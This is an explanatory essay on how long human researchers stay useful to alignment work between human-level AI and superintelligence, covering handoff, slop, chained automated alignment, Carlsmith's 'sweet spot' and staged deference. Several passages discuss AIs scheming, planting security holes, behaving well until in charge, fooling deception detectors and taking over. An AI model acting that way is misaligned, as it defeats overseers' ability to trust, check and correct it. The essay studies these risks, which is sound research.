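# How long humans stay useful to alignment research between human-level AI and superintelligence

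## The question and the terms it needs

Alignment research is the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Researchers design training methods, test models for unintended goals, build tools for reading a model's internal workings, and debate what "intended" should mean once a system is more capable than its makers. Some of this work is empirical, so an experiment can show whether a result holds. Other work is conceptual, and people have to judge it mainly by argument because no experiment or proof settles it.

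People have led alignment research from the start, but AI systems now do more and more of it. Taylor (2024) asked when human involvement will stop being useful, in a short post on the discussion forum LessWrong titled *When do alignment researchers retire?* Will it be after the first AI slightly better than humans, well into superintelligence, or somewhere in between?

The answer affects decisions people are making now. For a student who needs five years to become a good alignment researcher, the training is a good choice if human work still matters in year six, but a doubtful one if AI does everything better by year three. A funder choosing between training people and buying computing time for AI systems that do research has the same problem.

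### From human level to superintelligence

A human-level AGI (artificial general intelligence) is an AI system that can do nearly all cognitive work, including research, about as well as a skilled human. A slightly superhuman system is better than the best humans at most research tasks, though humans can still largely follow its work. A superintelligence is far better than the best humans, and large organisations of them, at all cognitive work.

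Other writers set these thresholds at different levels, which changes how much time lies between AGI and superintelligence. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, defines AGI as roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as its standard. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sets a much higher threshold in its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), which defines AGI as a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The median person cannot do alignment research, so human experts may still be plainly ahead at it for some time after AGI arrives by DeepMind's definition. Under the AI Futures Project's definition, AI has already matched those experts when AGI arrives.

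Definitions of superintelligence vary too. For Genewein and colleagues, a superintelligence would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and would need perhaps a tenth of the time. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) instead compares the system with individuals. Its lead over the best humans must be twice the best humans' lead over the median professional. The model also has a lower milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher", which matches the top human researcher in research taste (judgement about which problems and ideas are worth pursuing) and makes "all human researchers obsolete". This milestone concerns research on making AI more capable, and much of the dispute is about whether human alignment researchers would become obsolete at the same time.

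Human-level AGI and slightly superhuman systems each cover a range of capability rather than a single point, because AI improves unevenly across tasks, which researchers call jaggedness. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) measures jaggedness by subtracting the human average from a model's score on a task and dividing by the human standard deviation. The result is capped, for instance at 3 in either direction, so that one extreme score cannot dominate the rest. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below it on a set of visual puzzles. Morris and colleagues estimate that this puts it in about the top 3 per cent of human experts at the mathematics and the bottom 16 per cent of people at the puzzles. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, was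 above the human average on both, by 2.29 and 0.47 standard deviations, so it was still much further ahead at mathematics. Two tests cannot establish how capable a model is in general, and Morris and colleagues use them only to illustrate the method, but the example shows why anyone calling a model "human-level" needs to specify the task.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) illustrates the same thing with three hypothetical systems rated on ten mental faculties. The first falls below the human median on some of them, the second beats the median on all ten, and the third beats the best person in the sample on all ten. A real AI could take years to get from the first profile to the third. On the way, it could pass the best humans at reasoning while still trailing the median at something else, so there would be no single day when it reached human level.

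AI abilities have remained uneven despite very large gains. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's AI model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes the proof as 17 million lines of computer-checkable code. Two months earlier, Bhatia (2026) had noted in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* that AI models "can still make basic blunders". People have most to offer where a system is weak, and nobody can identify those weaknesses just from which tasks humans find hard.

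### Handoff

Handoff is the point when AIs take over nearly all safety research from humans, along with the strategic decisions about it. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* calls this "deferring to AIs". The AIs then do virtually all the work of building more capable and better aligned successors, deal with outside dangers such as rival AI projects, and decide on strategy.

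*Types of Handoff to AIs* (Kokotajlo, 2026) distinguishes trust handoff from decision handoff, which can happen at different times. Trust handoff means putting AIs in a position where they could seize control if they chose to. Decision handoff means letting AIs make the important decisions in practice, even if a human formally approves them. The paper compares decision handoff to a child king leaving his kingdom to a grand vizier. The king's word is still law, but anyone who wants to predict whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour should study the vizier.

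Both kinds come in degrees, without clear boundaries. One commenter on Kokotajlo's post objected that a company's employees could destroy it if they all decided to, yet it would be odd to say that the shareholders had "handed off trust" to them. The objection has some force. A company may pass through trust handoff without anyone deciding to or noticing when it happens.

### Four kinds of human involvement

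Taylor allowed for different answers for different kinds of work, and listed four.

People could provide data about human values. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* (2026) imagines AIs that show people competing plans and specifications (written statements of how an AI should behave), collect their opinions and revise the drafts. In one invented exchange, an AI asks someone to choose between two options. When the person picks one, the AI tells them they would probably want to read a certain essay before committing, and reports how much the essay would add to a score that tracks manipulation by AIs.

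A second role is the red team, people who look for evidence that a system is misaligned or check whether it deserves trust. Kokotajlo gives the example of a programmer who lets Claude write most of a codebase, knowing that the model could have planted security holes without anyone noticing. A human red team would search the code for such holes. It might also give the model an easy opportunity to plant one and see whether it does.

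People could also set the broad research agenda and delegate the rest. Africa (2026) argues in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that AI is rapidly automating the technical execution of alignment research, but that turning a vague concern into a precise question still takes human judgement. Suppose the concern is that a model hides what it knows. Someone has to decide whether to measure false statements, omissions, or mismatches between the model's internal states and its answers, and a thousand AI researchers may then spend a month working on the chosen measure.

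Finally, people could help where the AIs are technically weak. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* suggests philosophy, conceptual reasoning and large-scale forecasting as possible weak spots. It describes the AIs as users and the humans as assistants who answer the AIs' calls and comment on their documents, perhaps for a few months. For example, an AI might run every experiment in a study well but reason badly about whether the result would carry over to a far more capable model, so it could ask a person only that question.

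There is little reason to expect humans to stop being useful in all four roles at the same time. Their usefulness in red-teaming, agenda-setting and technical help depends on their skill. They are useful as a source of data about values because their values are the ones that count. No advance in AI changes that, although a capable enough AI might predict their answers without asking them.

### What "useful" means

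The useful window is the period in which adding human effort to alignment research makes a good outcome more likely than leaving it out. The comparison holds the AIs fixed and varies only the human part. The window is open as long as

P(good outcome | AIs with human effort) > P(good outcome | AIs alone).

The left-hand side has to account for the time AIs spend waiting for people, the effort of explaining things to them, and the mistakes people introduce. Someone who gives correct advice can therefore still fall outside the window if waiting for that advice lets a reckless competitor get ahead.

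Genewein and colleagues consider a similar test as a possible definition of superintelligence but choose a different one. Under this "human obsolescence" definition, a system is superintelligent when it performs virtually the same alone as it does with a large group of humans. They add that even such a system would need people to produce things that people find useful and worthwhile. Because the useful window is defined by comparing outcomes rather than levels of intelligence, it could stay open after humans can no longer add to the system's intelligence.

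Adding value in this sense differs from being competitive with AI labour. Humans are competitive when a project gains more by paying a person than by spending the same money on AI. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* defines an "automated coder" as coding AI that the leading AI company would keep if it had to give up either that AI or its human programmers. A company with such an AI could still keep its programmers, because programmers and AI together do better than AI alone.

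The Riemann proof may be a case of people adding value to work at which AI is very strong. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, stresses that Alpöge guided Claude for months, and doubts that any current AI could have found the proof by itself. This is Marcus's judgement, not an experimental result. Mathematics is also a favourable case because software can check the finished proof, whereas conceptual alignment research has no equivalent check.

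Being in charge is also a separate matter. Humans are in charge when they make the important decisions using their own judgement. Formal authority is not enough, as the example of the child king shows.

An invented laboratory shows how the dates can differ. In January 2031 its AIs start to run experiments on models' internal workings at a hundredth of the cost of human staff. Its people are no longer competitive, and the laboratory stops hiring. Three senior researchers stay on to review the work, and every few weeks one of them notices that an experiment does not test what the AIs thought it did. These catches improve the odds of a good outcome until March 2032, when the AIs begin to find all such errors first. The review then only causes delay, so the researchers no longer add value. Meanwhile the board decides which models to train, using its own judgement until 2035, when it begins to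 approve whatever the AIs recommend. If the board had begun to do that in June 2031, humans would have stopped being in charge nine months before they stopped adding value.

Writers on handoff want or expect different combinations of these. Redwood Research wants humans to keep control of long-run decisions about values even after human cognitive labour is uncompetitive. Kokotajlo expects most powerful actors to hand off trust too early and decisions too late, keeping a human "in the loop" long after people mostly get in the way. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* adds that AIs might return decisions to people if they concluded the handoff had been a mistake.

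### The condition and the three positions

All of this assumes that people survive the arrival of advanced AI and keep some control over it long enough for their work to matter. Seth Herd's reply to Taylor began with the alternative, "All being dead?" If an early system seizes control, human alignment research immediately stops being useful, whatever researchers could still have contributed. An estimate of the useful window therefore applies only to futures in which people have survived and kept some control up to that point, and it doesn't indicate how likely those futures are.

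Answers to Taylor's question are of three kinds. One is that human work matters mainly before the first slightly superhuman systems exist. Another is that it matters most around the time those systems appear, when people can study the AI they need to align and can still largely follow what it does. The third is that people stay useful well after superintelligence arrives, especially in working out what should happen with the future. Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on Taylor's post, thought this task could plausibly occupy humans for tens or hundreds of years.

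## The view that human work counts mainly before superhuman systems exist

The best-known defenders of this view are pessimists. They expect AI to surpass human ability too fast for anyone to learn from the transition, or the first AI researchers to make serious mistakes that nobody notices. Some more hopeful people also consider early human work very important, because they expect AIs to continue whatever research humans have begun.

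### Little time near human level

*The Problem* (2024), an essay by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presents a well-known version of the pessimistic case. MIRI has worked on alignment for about two decades.

MIRI expects AI to spend little time near human level. Once computers can do a task at all, they have usually gone on to do it far better and faster than people. In the board game Go, AI took about a year to go from never winning a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. AlphaGo Zero began with no knowledge of human games or strategy and was better than every human player three days later. MIRI thinks AI also spent little or no time at the level of top professionals in predicting protein structures.

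Games and proteins are narrow tasks, so MIRI gives further reasons to expect the same in research. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. The birth canal limited how large evolution could make the human brain, but developers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. Evolution did not shape people for science, and they are poor even at mental arithmetic, so the best human scientists are probably far below the limit of what is possible. AIs can also help improve AI, which speeds up the next round of improvement.

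A short interval would matter less if methods developed on weak systems reliably worked on strong ones. MIRI doubts this because many of the problems don't appear until a system is strong enough to be dangerous. It compares testing an AI in a harmless setting to testing a candidate for high office by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching, which would teach you nothing about what they would do with real power.

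The argument then runs as follows:

1. AI will pass quickly from about the level of the best human researchers to far beyond it.
2. Weaker systems reveal only some of the problems of aligning a superintelligence, and methods that work on them may fail on it.
3. If alignment fails in a superintelligence, nobody will get a second try.
4. So people must solve the central problem before anyone builds a superintelligence, or nobody should build one.

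MIRI wants nobody to build a superintelligence until there is a scientific consensus that it can be done safely. It doubts that even a well-funded crash programme would solve alignment, partly because few people can tell a real solution from a wrong one. Its research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90 per cent unless governments act aggressively and soon. They think that solving alignment could take several generations of researchers. Under MIRI's plan, humans could therefore work on alignment for many decades before anyone builds a superintelligence.

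The claim about speed has drawn the most criticism from other people who worry about AI. In an earlier version of the essay, MIRI wrote that AI becomes vastly better than people at a task as soon as it can do the task at all, or very soon afterwards. A commenter on LessWrong replied that this was false of chess, Go, mathematics, essay writing and programming. One of the essay's defenders largely agreed, noting that chess programs played at a roughly human level in the mid-1960s and took about forty years to become far better than people, while Go programs took about eight years, starting in 2009. MIRI has since removed the sentence.

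One year and eight years can both be right for Go, because the shorter figure starts when programs matched the weakest professionals and the longer one starts when they could play a reasonable game. The longer measure seems the better guide for alignment research. A professional Go player gains little from a program that loses to every professional, but an alignment researcher can gain a lot from an AI that runs experiments well, even if it is worse than the researcher at choosing them. AlphaGo Zero could also learn by playing against itself and seeing who won, which an AI alignment researcher would be unable to do. How long AI will stay near human level at research depends largely on how much it speeds up its own development, and forecasters disagree widely about that.

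Another commenter on the essay thought that three years with near-human AIs would make an AI takeover about three times less likely, because the danger would be obvious to far more people by then and researchers could study the AIs directly, use them for research, and use them to guard against stronger systems that nobody trusts. The factor of three is one person's judgement, and that person still put the chance of takeover at about 35 per cent.

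Defenders of the essay answered that even if progress is slow, alignment still has to be right the first time. They compared AI to a dragon growing up in a city. However slowly it grows, its keepers can learn only while it is too small to burn the city down, and they can't be sure that the lessons will hold once it is full-grown.

The commenter replied by distinguishing the level of ability at which AIs start to plot against their developers from the level at which they could win. If AIs start plotting long before they could win, developers can catch them and learn which remedies work. If AIs could win long before they would want to, people will for a while have helpers that are more capable than themselves and not hostile. The worst case is that AIs reach both levels at about the same time. The commenter saw no strong reason to expect that, unless progress is so fast that AIs reach even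 widely separated levels within months of each other.

One defender answered with a hypothetical example in which 24 things change between AIs that can't take over and AIs that can. Careful researchers might see early signs of twelve and think of another six in advance, leaving six that nobody has prepared for. Nobody knows the real numbers, and some unforeseen changes might be harmless. But more time with near-human AIs would probably help researchers find more of them, so the first premise matters even to people mainly worried about the second.

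### Slop and the first AI researcher

If the interval between human-level AI and superintelligence lasts three years, the obvious plan is to have near-human AIs do the alignment research. Critics say this plan is circular, because people would have to solve most of the alignment problem before they could trust an AI to work on it.

MIRI argues that alignment research consists of long projects with many obstacles, and that solving problems over a long period is "essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behavior". The goals of an AI that can do this research well would therefore already matter. People would also need to know that its results are right and don't merely look right, and that the successors it helps to design will stay aligned. On this view, these are the hardest parts of aligning a superintelligence, so someone who had dealt with them would have little left to delegate to the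 AI.

Slop is work that passes a shallow review but is wrong. In *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, Demski (2025) describes asking AI models for proofs and getting plausible arguments that assumed their conclusion in one of the steps. Newer models wrote more convincing proofs, and Demski took longer to find the flaws. AI has since become much better at mathematics, and software can check formal proofs, but no software can check an argument that a training method will keep a superintelligence honest.

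Demski quotes a story by another alignment researcher, John Wentworth, about how slop could lead to disaster. A laboratory builds an AI that greatly speeds up research, and its alignment team asks the AI how to align a superintelligence. The answer looks good but is wrong. The team can't safely test the answer, because a real test would mean building a superintelligence. The team also hasn't learned from its earlier work on weaker models what to look for. It concludes that it has solved the problem, and the laboratory lets the AI improve itself, after which it is too late to fix the mistake even if someone notices it.

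No AI in this story is trying to deceive anyone. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, also set sabotage aside and ask what could still go wrong. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute, and they describe AI development as a series of agents, each more capable than the last. Agent N and its human colleagues do the research needed to align Agent N+1, and then estimate

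P(Agent N+1 is not scheming | evidence),

where "scheming" means covertly pursuing a hidden goal. If the estimate is high enough, the laboratory deploys Agent N+1, which helps to produce the same estimate for Agent N+2.

A small error could pass along this chain, as in this hypothetical example. Agent 1 develops a probe, a tool that looks for signs of deception inside a model. The probe works on models that lie about facts, and Agent 1 wrongly concludes that it also works on models that hide their plans. Agent 1 tests Agent 2 with the probe and finds nothing. Agent 2 has learned from Agent 1's research, so it trusts the probe and uses it on Agent 3. By the fifth agent, the laboratory has four clean results and more confidence in the probe than it did at the start, although nobody has tested whether the probe can find a hidden plan.

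The risk can add up even if each step is fairly safe. If each of ten steps has an independent 5 per cent chance of letting a serious error through, the chance that none does is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. Later agents might catch some earlier errors, but Bowkis and colleagues warn that AIs with the same weights, training methods and data are likely to make related mistakes, so a later agent may well miss what an earlier one missed.

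They also expect AI mistakes to be harder to catch than human ones. Developers train AIs to produce work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Some will be mistakes no human colleague would make. An AI might save a test for scheming as "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Later work exposes earlier errors in most sciences, but in alignment an overconfident assessment could lead developers to deploy a dangerous AI before anyone finds the error.

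A commenter on Demski's post objected that an AI whose work is slop is an AI that doesn't work well. If its ideas about safety sound good but fail, its ideas for improving itself should fail too, and it would never become a superintelligence. Demski replied that developers can quickly test a change's short-term effects. They throw away the ideas that fail and keep the ones that seem to work, including some that cause trouble much later. For example, a new training method might raise a model's test scores within a day but also make it slightly more willing to hide its mistakes, which nobody would discover for months. This seems a good answer, because an AI can become more capable even if only some of its ideas work, and developers can see which ones do.

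The commenter also thought that slop mattered little. He or she argued that building a superintelligence is easier than building an aligned one, because developers can use trial and error, so they will probably manage it first. It would then make little difference whether the AI assistants had given a wrong answer about alignment or admitted that they had none. Demski thought it would make a large difference, since a laboratory might stop if its own AI told it that the problem was still unsolved. Who is right depends on how laboratories would behave under pressure from competitors, which better AI research tools would not settle.

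The circularity argument is weaker against AIs of limited ability. One LessWrong writer used to expect that any AI able to do scientific work could also take over the world, but gave up the idea because AIs now do basic safety research and can't take over. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AIs worked on ten known alignment failures and were compared with 28 people who had experience in technical AI safety. The study covered only failures that benchmarks or automated tools can measure, and its results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

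People don't need to solve the whole alignment problem before an AI can do useful alignment research. Critics of the plan can still argue that people need to solve most of it before they let AIs judge work for which there is no test. Bowkis and colleagues stop short of calling that impossible, and want researchers to train AIs to be reliable at tasks that people judge badly. Researchers could either train the AIs on easier tasks and predict how well the skill carries over, or improve scalable oversight, the methods by which a weaker overseer supervises a stronger AI.

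### Leaving AIs something to continue

Early human work could also matter a great deal if AIs turn out to be good and trustworthy researchers. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (Nesov, 2025) argues that it is worth starting research that might take humans decades to make useful, even though people who expect powerful AI soon commonly worry that there is no point. AIs may take over the work, and people can use even an incomplete research agenda to direct them. Without one, people would have to rely more heavily on the AIs' own judgement about what is worth doing.

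Nesov is thinking of fields such as decision theory and agent foundations, which tries to describe mathematically what it means for a system to have goals and act on them. Neither is likely to help with the AI models of the next few years, but the better people understand a field, the better they can direct AIs to work on it. Suppose someone spends two years trying to define what it would mean for an AI to keep its goals while it redesigns itself. They fail, but they find three cases that any good definition has to handle. A laboratory can then give those cases to its AIs that do research, which is a much better start than asking them to "solve alignment".

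Nesov points out that this argument works even for someone who is certain that powerful AI is only a few years away. It assumes that the AIs will be capable and honest enough to do the work, so it doesn't help anyone who accepts all of the circularity argument. Early human work still offers some protection against slop, because people with a clear idea of what a solution must do are harder to fool.

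Several people who replied to Nesov doubted that the AIs would ever take up the work. Nikola Jurkovic pointed out that somebody has to decide that they should. If the leaders of an AI laboratory don't respect a line of research, their AIs probably won't work on it, so researchers should spend more time making their ideas credible. Wentworth disagreed because he expects laboratories to keep selling access to nearly their best models, which outside researchers can set to work on whatever they like. Others thought laboratories might keep the computing power, or the models themselves, for their own use. Having models that are three months behind may not matter much to outsiders today, but it could be a very large gap once AI is speeding up AI research.

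Charbel-Raphaël, another commenter, accepted that an unfinished agenda is better than none but thought short timelines still made long-term research about ten times less valuable. Time spent on distant theory can't go to policy or the safety of existing models. A mistaken agenda could also do harm by sending AIs in the wrong direction. Charbel-Raphaël also suspected some wishful thinking, since theorists have an obvious motive to believe their work will keep its value.

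### Early and late work

In 2014, before today's AI models existed, the philosopher Toby Ord considered when to work on reducing existential risks, meaning threats of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. His paper *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* gives one main reason to work late and several reasons to work early.

The reason to do AI safety work later is that people are "nearsighted" about the future. Someone who spends ten years on one approach may later find that the danger lay elsewhere, or that others would have done the work anyway. It is easier to see what to do when the danger is closer.

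Other kinds of work do more good early. The sooner someone corrects a field's direction, the less effort it wastes. People who learn useful skills early have longer to use them. An hour spent bringing others into a field might lead to a hundred hours of work later. Research may also have serial depth, meaning that each stage has to wait for the one before it, in which case adding more people at the end can't make up for a late start. Ord was least sure of this last point, because examples from business suggested delays of a couple of years at most.

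Ord thought that research on a specific risk could easily be worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as it would be later, while work that helped the field grow or change direction could be worth ten times as much. He therefore recommended mostly groundwork for the next decade and more direct research in the decades after that. These numbers were guesses, and he relied on a survey of experts whose median estimate was a 50 per cent chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. The decade he recommended for groundwork is now over, and powerful AI looks much closer than it did in 2014.

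Ord was thinking about human labour, but AIs that can do research strengthen the case for waiting, since an AI may soon do in a week what takes a person a year. Jurkovic suggested putting off projects that need a lot of engineering until AI has made engineering much easier. Nesov's argument favours starting on theory now. If AIs will continue the research that people start, even an unfinished theory helps to set the direction of a much larger effort, and Ord thought people should set direction early. The need to do some research in sequence could favour either waiting or starting now. AIs may get through the stages of a long project much faster than people, but any stage that people complete now is one the AIs won't have to do when time is shortest.

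### Whether to train new researchers

These arguments affect plans for training new researchers most directly. A LessWrong writer who mostly agreed with Nesov about research disagreed with him about training. The writer argued that if AI will soon do alignment research safely and better than people, there is little point in putting newcomers through alignment training programmes such as MATS. Companies may want a few people to manage large groups of AIs doing research, but they should probably not give those jobs to beginners. The writer thought most of the good that people could still do would come from making sure that companies build such an AI, use it to solve alignment and act on its solution before they build something they can't control. The writer allowed for a period of "weeks to years" in which people and AIs would usefully work together.

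Jurkovic was more hopeful about jobs. AIs may become very good at carrying out research before they are good at managing it, and AI companies would then be eager to hire human experts to supervise the AIs. But companies would choose people with visible credentials or good contacts, so a newcomer would need both by then. Wentworth advised learning how to get good work out of AI researchers, which doesn't depend on being hired.

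People can make decisions without being sure how long the useful window will last. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends considering how likely each possible timeline is and how much good a given strategy would do if it came about, which Forethought calls leverage.

Suppose that training a newcomer takes a year and takes up half a year of an experienced researcher's time. The period in which human research is useful has a 25 per cent chance of ending after one year, a 25 per cent chance of ending after three, and a 50 per cent chance of ending after ten. The newcomer would then contribute zero, two or nine years of research, an average of five. If the newcomer is as good as the experienced researcher and every year of research is worth the same, training is clearly the better choice. It stops being better only if research in the one-year case is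 worth more than 37 times as much as research in the other two. A few months of work just before a crisis might be that valuable, but that claim would need an argument.

MIRI, by contrast, doesn't expect researchers to solve alignment in time if progress towards superintelligence continues at its present pace, even with new recruits. If governments stop that progress for several generations, a student who starts now could work on alignment for a whole career and train their successors.

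## The view that human work counts most around the first superhuman systems

In a reply to Taylor, Seth Herd expects that, in futures where people survive, some will do technical alignment research for a few years between AGI and superintelligence. During those years AI would pass through a "parahuman band", where it is better than people at some cognitive tasks and worse at others. Herd thinks human work on alignment will be most intense and most important in this band, and that alignment will be out of human hands once AI moves past it.

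The main reason for this view is that researchers will know what sort of mind they are aligning. In 2014, when Ord was writing, they had to guess how advanced AI would work. A near-human AI would end much of that guessing. If it tended to hide its mistakes, for example, researchers could find the stage of training at which the behavior appears, change that stage, and train another copy to see whether the behavior goes away.

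Herd expects people to fill three of the four roles on Taylor's list: looking for misalignment, setting the research agenda and helping where the AIs are weak. Their work would change as the AIs improve. For example, a researcher might spend the spring correcting an AI's experimental designs. By the autumn the designs might need no correction, and the researcher might instead judge whether the results apply to the next model.

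All this assumes that the AI roughly follows instructions while it passes through the band. Herd calls that only "somewhat likely" and puts the chance of catastrophe at about 50 per cent.

AIs will probably do a growing share of the research throughout this period. Human work could still matter more than before, because one person's decision may direct the research of thousands of AIs or settle whether anyone should trust them.

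### The sweet spot

*AI for AI safety*, published by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in March 2025, describes a similar period in more detail. Carlsmith starts from two feedback loops. In the capability loop, AIs help build more capable AIs, which are then even better at helping. In the safety loop, people use the AIs they can already handle safely to prepare for more capable ones. These AIs might do alignment research, estimate how dangerous a planned system would be, or help people slow development, for instance by designing a way for two countries to check that neither is secretly training a larger model.

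A developer stays safe as long as it knows how to handle its most capable AI. The safety loop can keep this true by quickly raising the level of AI that people can handle, or by helping to hold capabilities back. But holding capabilities back means the safety loop can't use better AIs.

Carlsmith doesn't think people can do the safety work alone while AIs do the capability work. Unless developers slow down a great deal, they would soon have AIs they couldn't control. He therefore looks for a "sweet spot", a level of capability at which AIs can do a lot for safety without being able to do too much harm.

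This zone begins when AIs become capable enough to improve safety work radically, provided that people can get them to apply their abilities to it. It ends when AIs become able to take over despite people's defences. Within the zone, people can get a great deal of help from AIs without relying on the AIs' good intentions, because even an AI that wanted power would have no realistic way to seize it.

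People can raise the upper edge of the zone, for example by using AIs to find and repair security holes across the internet. A rogue AI would then have more trouble stealing computing power, so a more capable AI would still fall inside the zone. The lower edge depends on the task. An AI might be good enough to help governments negotiate long before it is good enough at alignment research.

The strategy is to reach the sweet spot, where AIs are capable enough to help and people still have some protection against them. People would then try to stay there as long as possible, get the AIs to work properly on safety, and have them do an enormous amount of that work. Suppose governments can agree on only one year in which nobody trains a more capable model. If they use it too early, people will have to do most of the work at human speed, but if they wait until AIs could already take over, the year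 itself will be dangerous.

Carlsmith doesn't consider this a decisive argument for waiting. Slowing down early may not reduce the willingness to slow down later. Governments that practise early may find later agreements easier, because they will already have inspectors and some experience of working together. A developer that races ahead while promising to slow down at the last moment also gives everyone good reason to doubt the promise.

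Carlsmith calls the range above the sweet spot the "spicy zone", where AIs could take over and people rely on them not to. Entering it amounts to what Kokotajlo calls trust handoff. The danger increases as AIs gain more ways to take over and as fewer of them would have to cooperate to do it. People can still use AIs for safety research there, but they need to learn enough about the AIs' motives first. Carlsmith expects that limiting what a superintelligence can do will not be enough to make it safe.

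There may be no period when AIs can transform safety research but can't yet take over, or the period may be too short for people to make use of them. People might also fail to notice that they had reached it.

An AI trying to take over would probably have to align its own successors, so it would need to be good at alignment research. This is one argument for expecting a period when AIs can do such research but haven't taken over. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, concludes that someone will probably have AIs this capable for at least some time before any takeover. This is only modestly reassuring, because that time could be a week, and an AI might be able to do the research but unwilling to do it honestly. An AI might also take over through hacking and persuasion while still poor at conceptual research. Redwood Research thinks a takeover before AIs can fully automate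 safety work is unlikely, but doesn't rule it out.

A commenter on the sweet-spot essay objected that it treats capability as a single line and mostly considers one developer. Each developer has its own most capable AI and its own ability to handle it, and humanity's survival depends on all of them. A careful company could spend a productive year in the sweet spot while a careless rival left it. Carlsmith replied that he had mentioned these complications elsewhere and had deliberately kept the model simple. The sweet spot is still just as useful to a developer in it, but one developer can't decide alone how long everyone stays there.

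### Building a replacement

An alignment MVP (minimum viable product) is an AI that can safely do alignment research at the level of the best humans. Jan Leike introduced the term in a 2022 proposal, and in 2023 OpenAI made a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" the goal of its superalignment team.

Carlsmith used to judge the difficulty of alignment by asking how hard it would be for humans to align a superintelligence without AI help. He now thinks that was the wrong question, for the following reasons:

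1. Building an alignment MVP is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence.
2. So if people could build an aligned superintelligence unaided, they could also build an alignment MVP and use its help.
3. People may be able to build an alignment MVP even if they could never align a superintelligence unaided.

The argument seems sound as a comparison of what people know how to build. An aligned superintelligence could do alignment research safely, so anyone who knew how to build one would already know how to build an MVP. But people might mistake another system for an MVP, and if they relied on that system's research, they would face the danger of slop.

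People would have plenty to do before an MVP existed. Alignment is a young field, with few examples of excellent research for an AI to learn from and few experts who can grade its attempts. People would also have to do a lot of unglamorous engineering and secure enough computing power for the project.

Humans may still have plenty to do after the first superhuman systems arrive. Carlsmith distinguishes an alignment MVP from a handoff because an AI may match the best human researchers while its safety still depends on human supervision. In principle, this could be true even of significantly superhuman AI researchers. Supervision wouldn't always slow them down, since people could review the research as it continued and step in only when they found a problem.

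Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, describes his goal as putting himself out of a job. He thinks human researchers should concentrate on replacing themselves safely and leave most of the work of aligning superintelligence to their replacements. Those AIs could build slightly more capable successors and hand the work to them, and so on. Weaker AIs are easier to evaluate, so the first handoff should be easier to get right than trying to align superintelligence directly. The replacements would also work fast, doing five years of work in six months at ten times human speed, and they could study the systems they needed to align.

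Clymer sets two conditions for a handoff. The AIs must be more capable than the people they replace at everything the task requires, and they must be trustworthy, meaning about as safe during the task as they were in tests. A developer could check the first condition by leaving all safety research from 2024 out of an AI's training data and seeing whether the AI can rediscover the results. Clymer expects trustworthiness to be harder to establish.

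Clymer asks whether a handoff would be safer than continued human oversight, which is a lower bar than whether it would be safe. Human overseers make mistakes, leak secrets and stop paying attention to alarms. At some point they also can't keep up. He imagines AIs that complete 10,000 four-hour research tasks every day while a person approves the results by pressing a button. That is 40,000 hours of work a day, as much as 5,000 people do in eight-hour shifts. The person would still have formal authority but almost no effect on safety.

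Critics asked Clymer what a developer should do if it discovers that an AI plans to behave well only until it is in charge. Training the AI not to have such thoughts might just teach it to hide them. One reply was to discard the model, train another by a different method, and use the detector only to test the new model. This should help, because the new model never trains against the detector. But a developer who tries enough methods and keeps the first model to pass may still end up with one that fools the detector.

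### Deferring in stages

In a February 2026 post, Redwood Research considers when and how developers should defer to AIs. It recommends deferring to AIs that are only slightly more capable than safety research and strategy require. It suggests that the first such AIs should probably be no more capable than top human experts, though faster and more numerous.

AIs at this level are less likely to scheme than more capable ones, and people can oversee and control them more easily. They also do less damage if somebody steals them. They should be fast enough, since Redwood suggests they might run more than 30 times as fast as humans.

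Waiting for faster AIs may save little time. Suppose people need six months to prepare for the handoff, and the work after it would take humans twenty months. AIs working 20 times as fast as humans would finish that work in one month, and AIs working 500 times as fast would finish it in about a day, so the faster AIs would cut the total only from seven months to six. They would save much more if the remaining work would take humans twenty years, because AIs working at 20 times human speed would still need a year. Redwood Research thinks speed after the handoff is unlikely to be the main constraint, and points out that the first AIs could decide to defer to faster successors.

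Redwood also worries that companies will delay the handoff because it sounds frightening, but keep training more capable AIs, which would make the eventual handoff more dangerous. Redwood does favour slowing capabilities progress to prepare better.

The handoff can happen in stages. Under partial deference, a developer trusts AIs with some tasks and leaves others to people, or keeps safeguards that would catch some kinds of misbehaviour. For instance, if the AIs are good at everything except strategy, people can keep making strategic decisions until later AIs are ready to make them.

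An imaginary safety team might divide its work like this:

| Task | Before deference | Partial deference | Full deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code and running experiments | People, with AI help | AIs, with spot checks by people | AIs |
| Choosing experiments | People | People, from AI proposals | AIs |
| Looking for signs of scheming | People, with AI monitors | People and AIs | AIs |
| Deciding whether to trust the next model | People | People, with AI evidence | AIs |
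| Judging conceptual arguments | People | People | AIs, which may ask for advice |
| Deciding when to build a more capable model | People | People, with AI advice | AIs |
| Dealing with dangers from rival projects | People | People and AIs | AIs |
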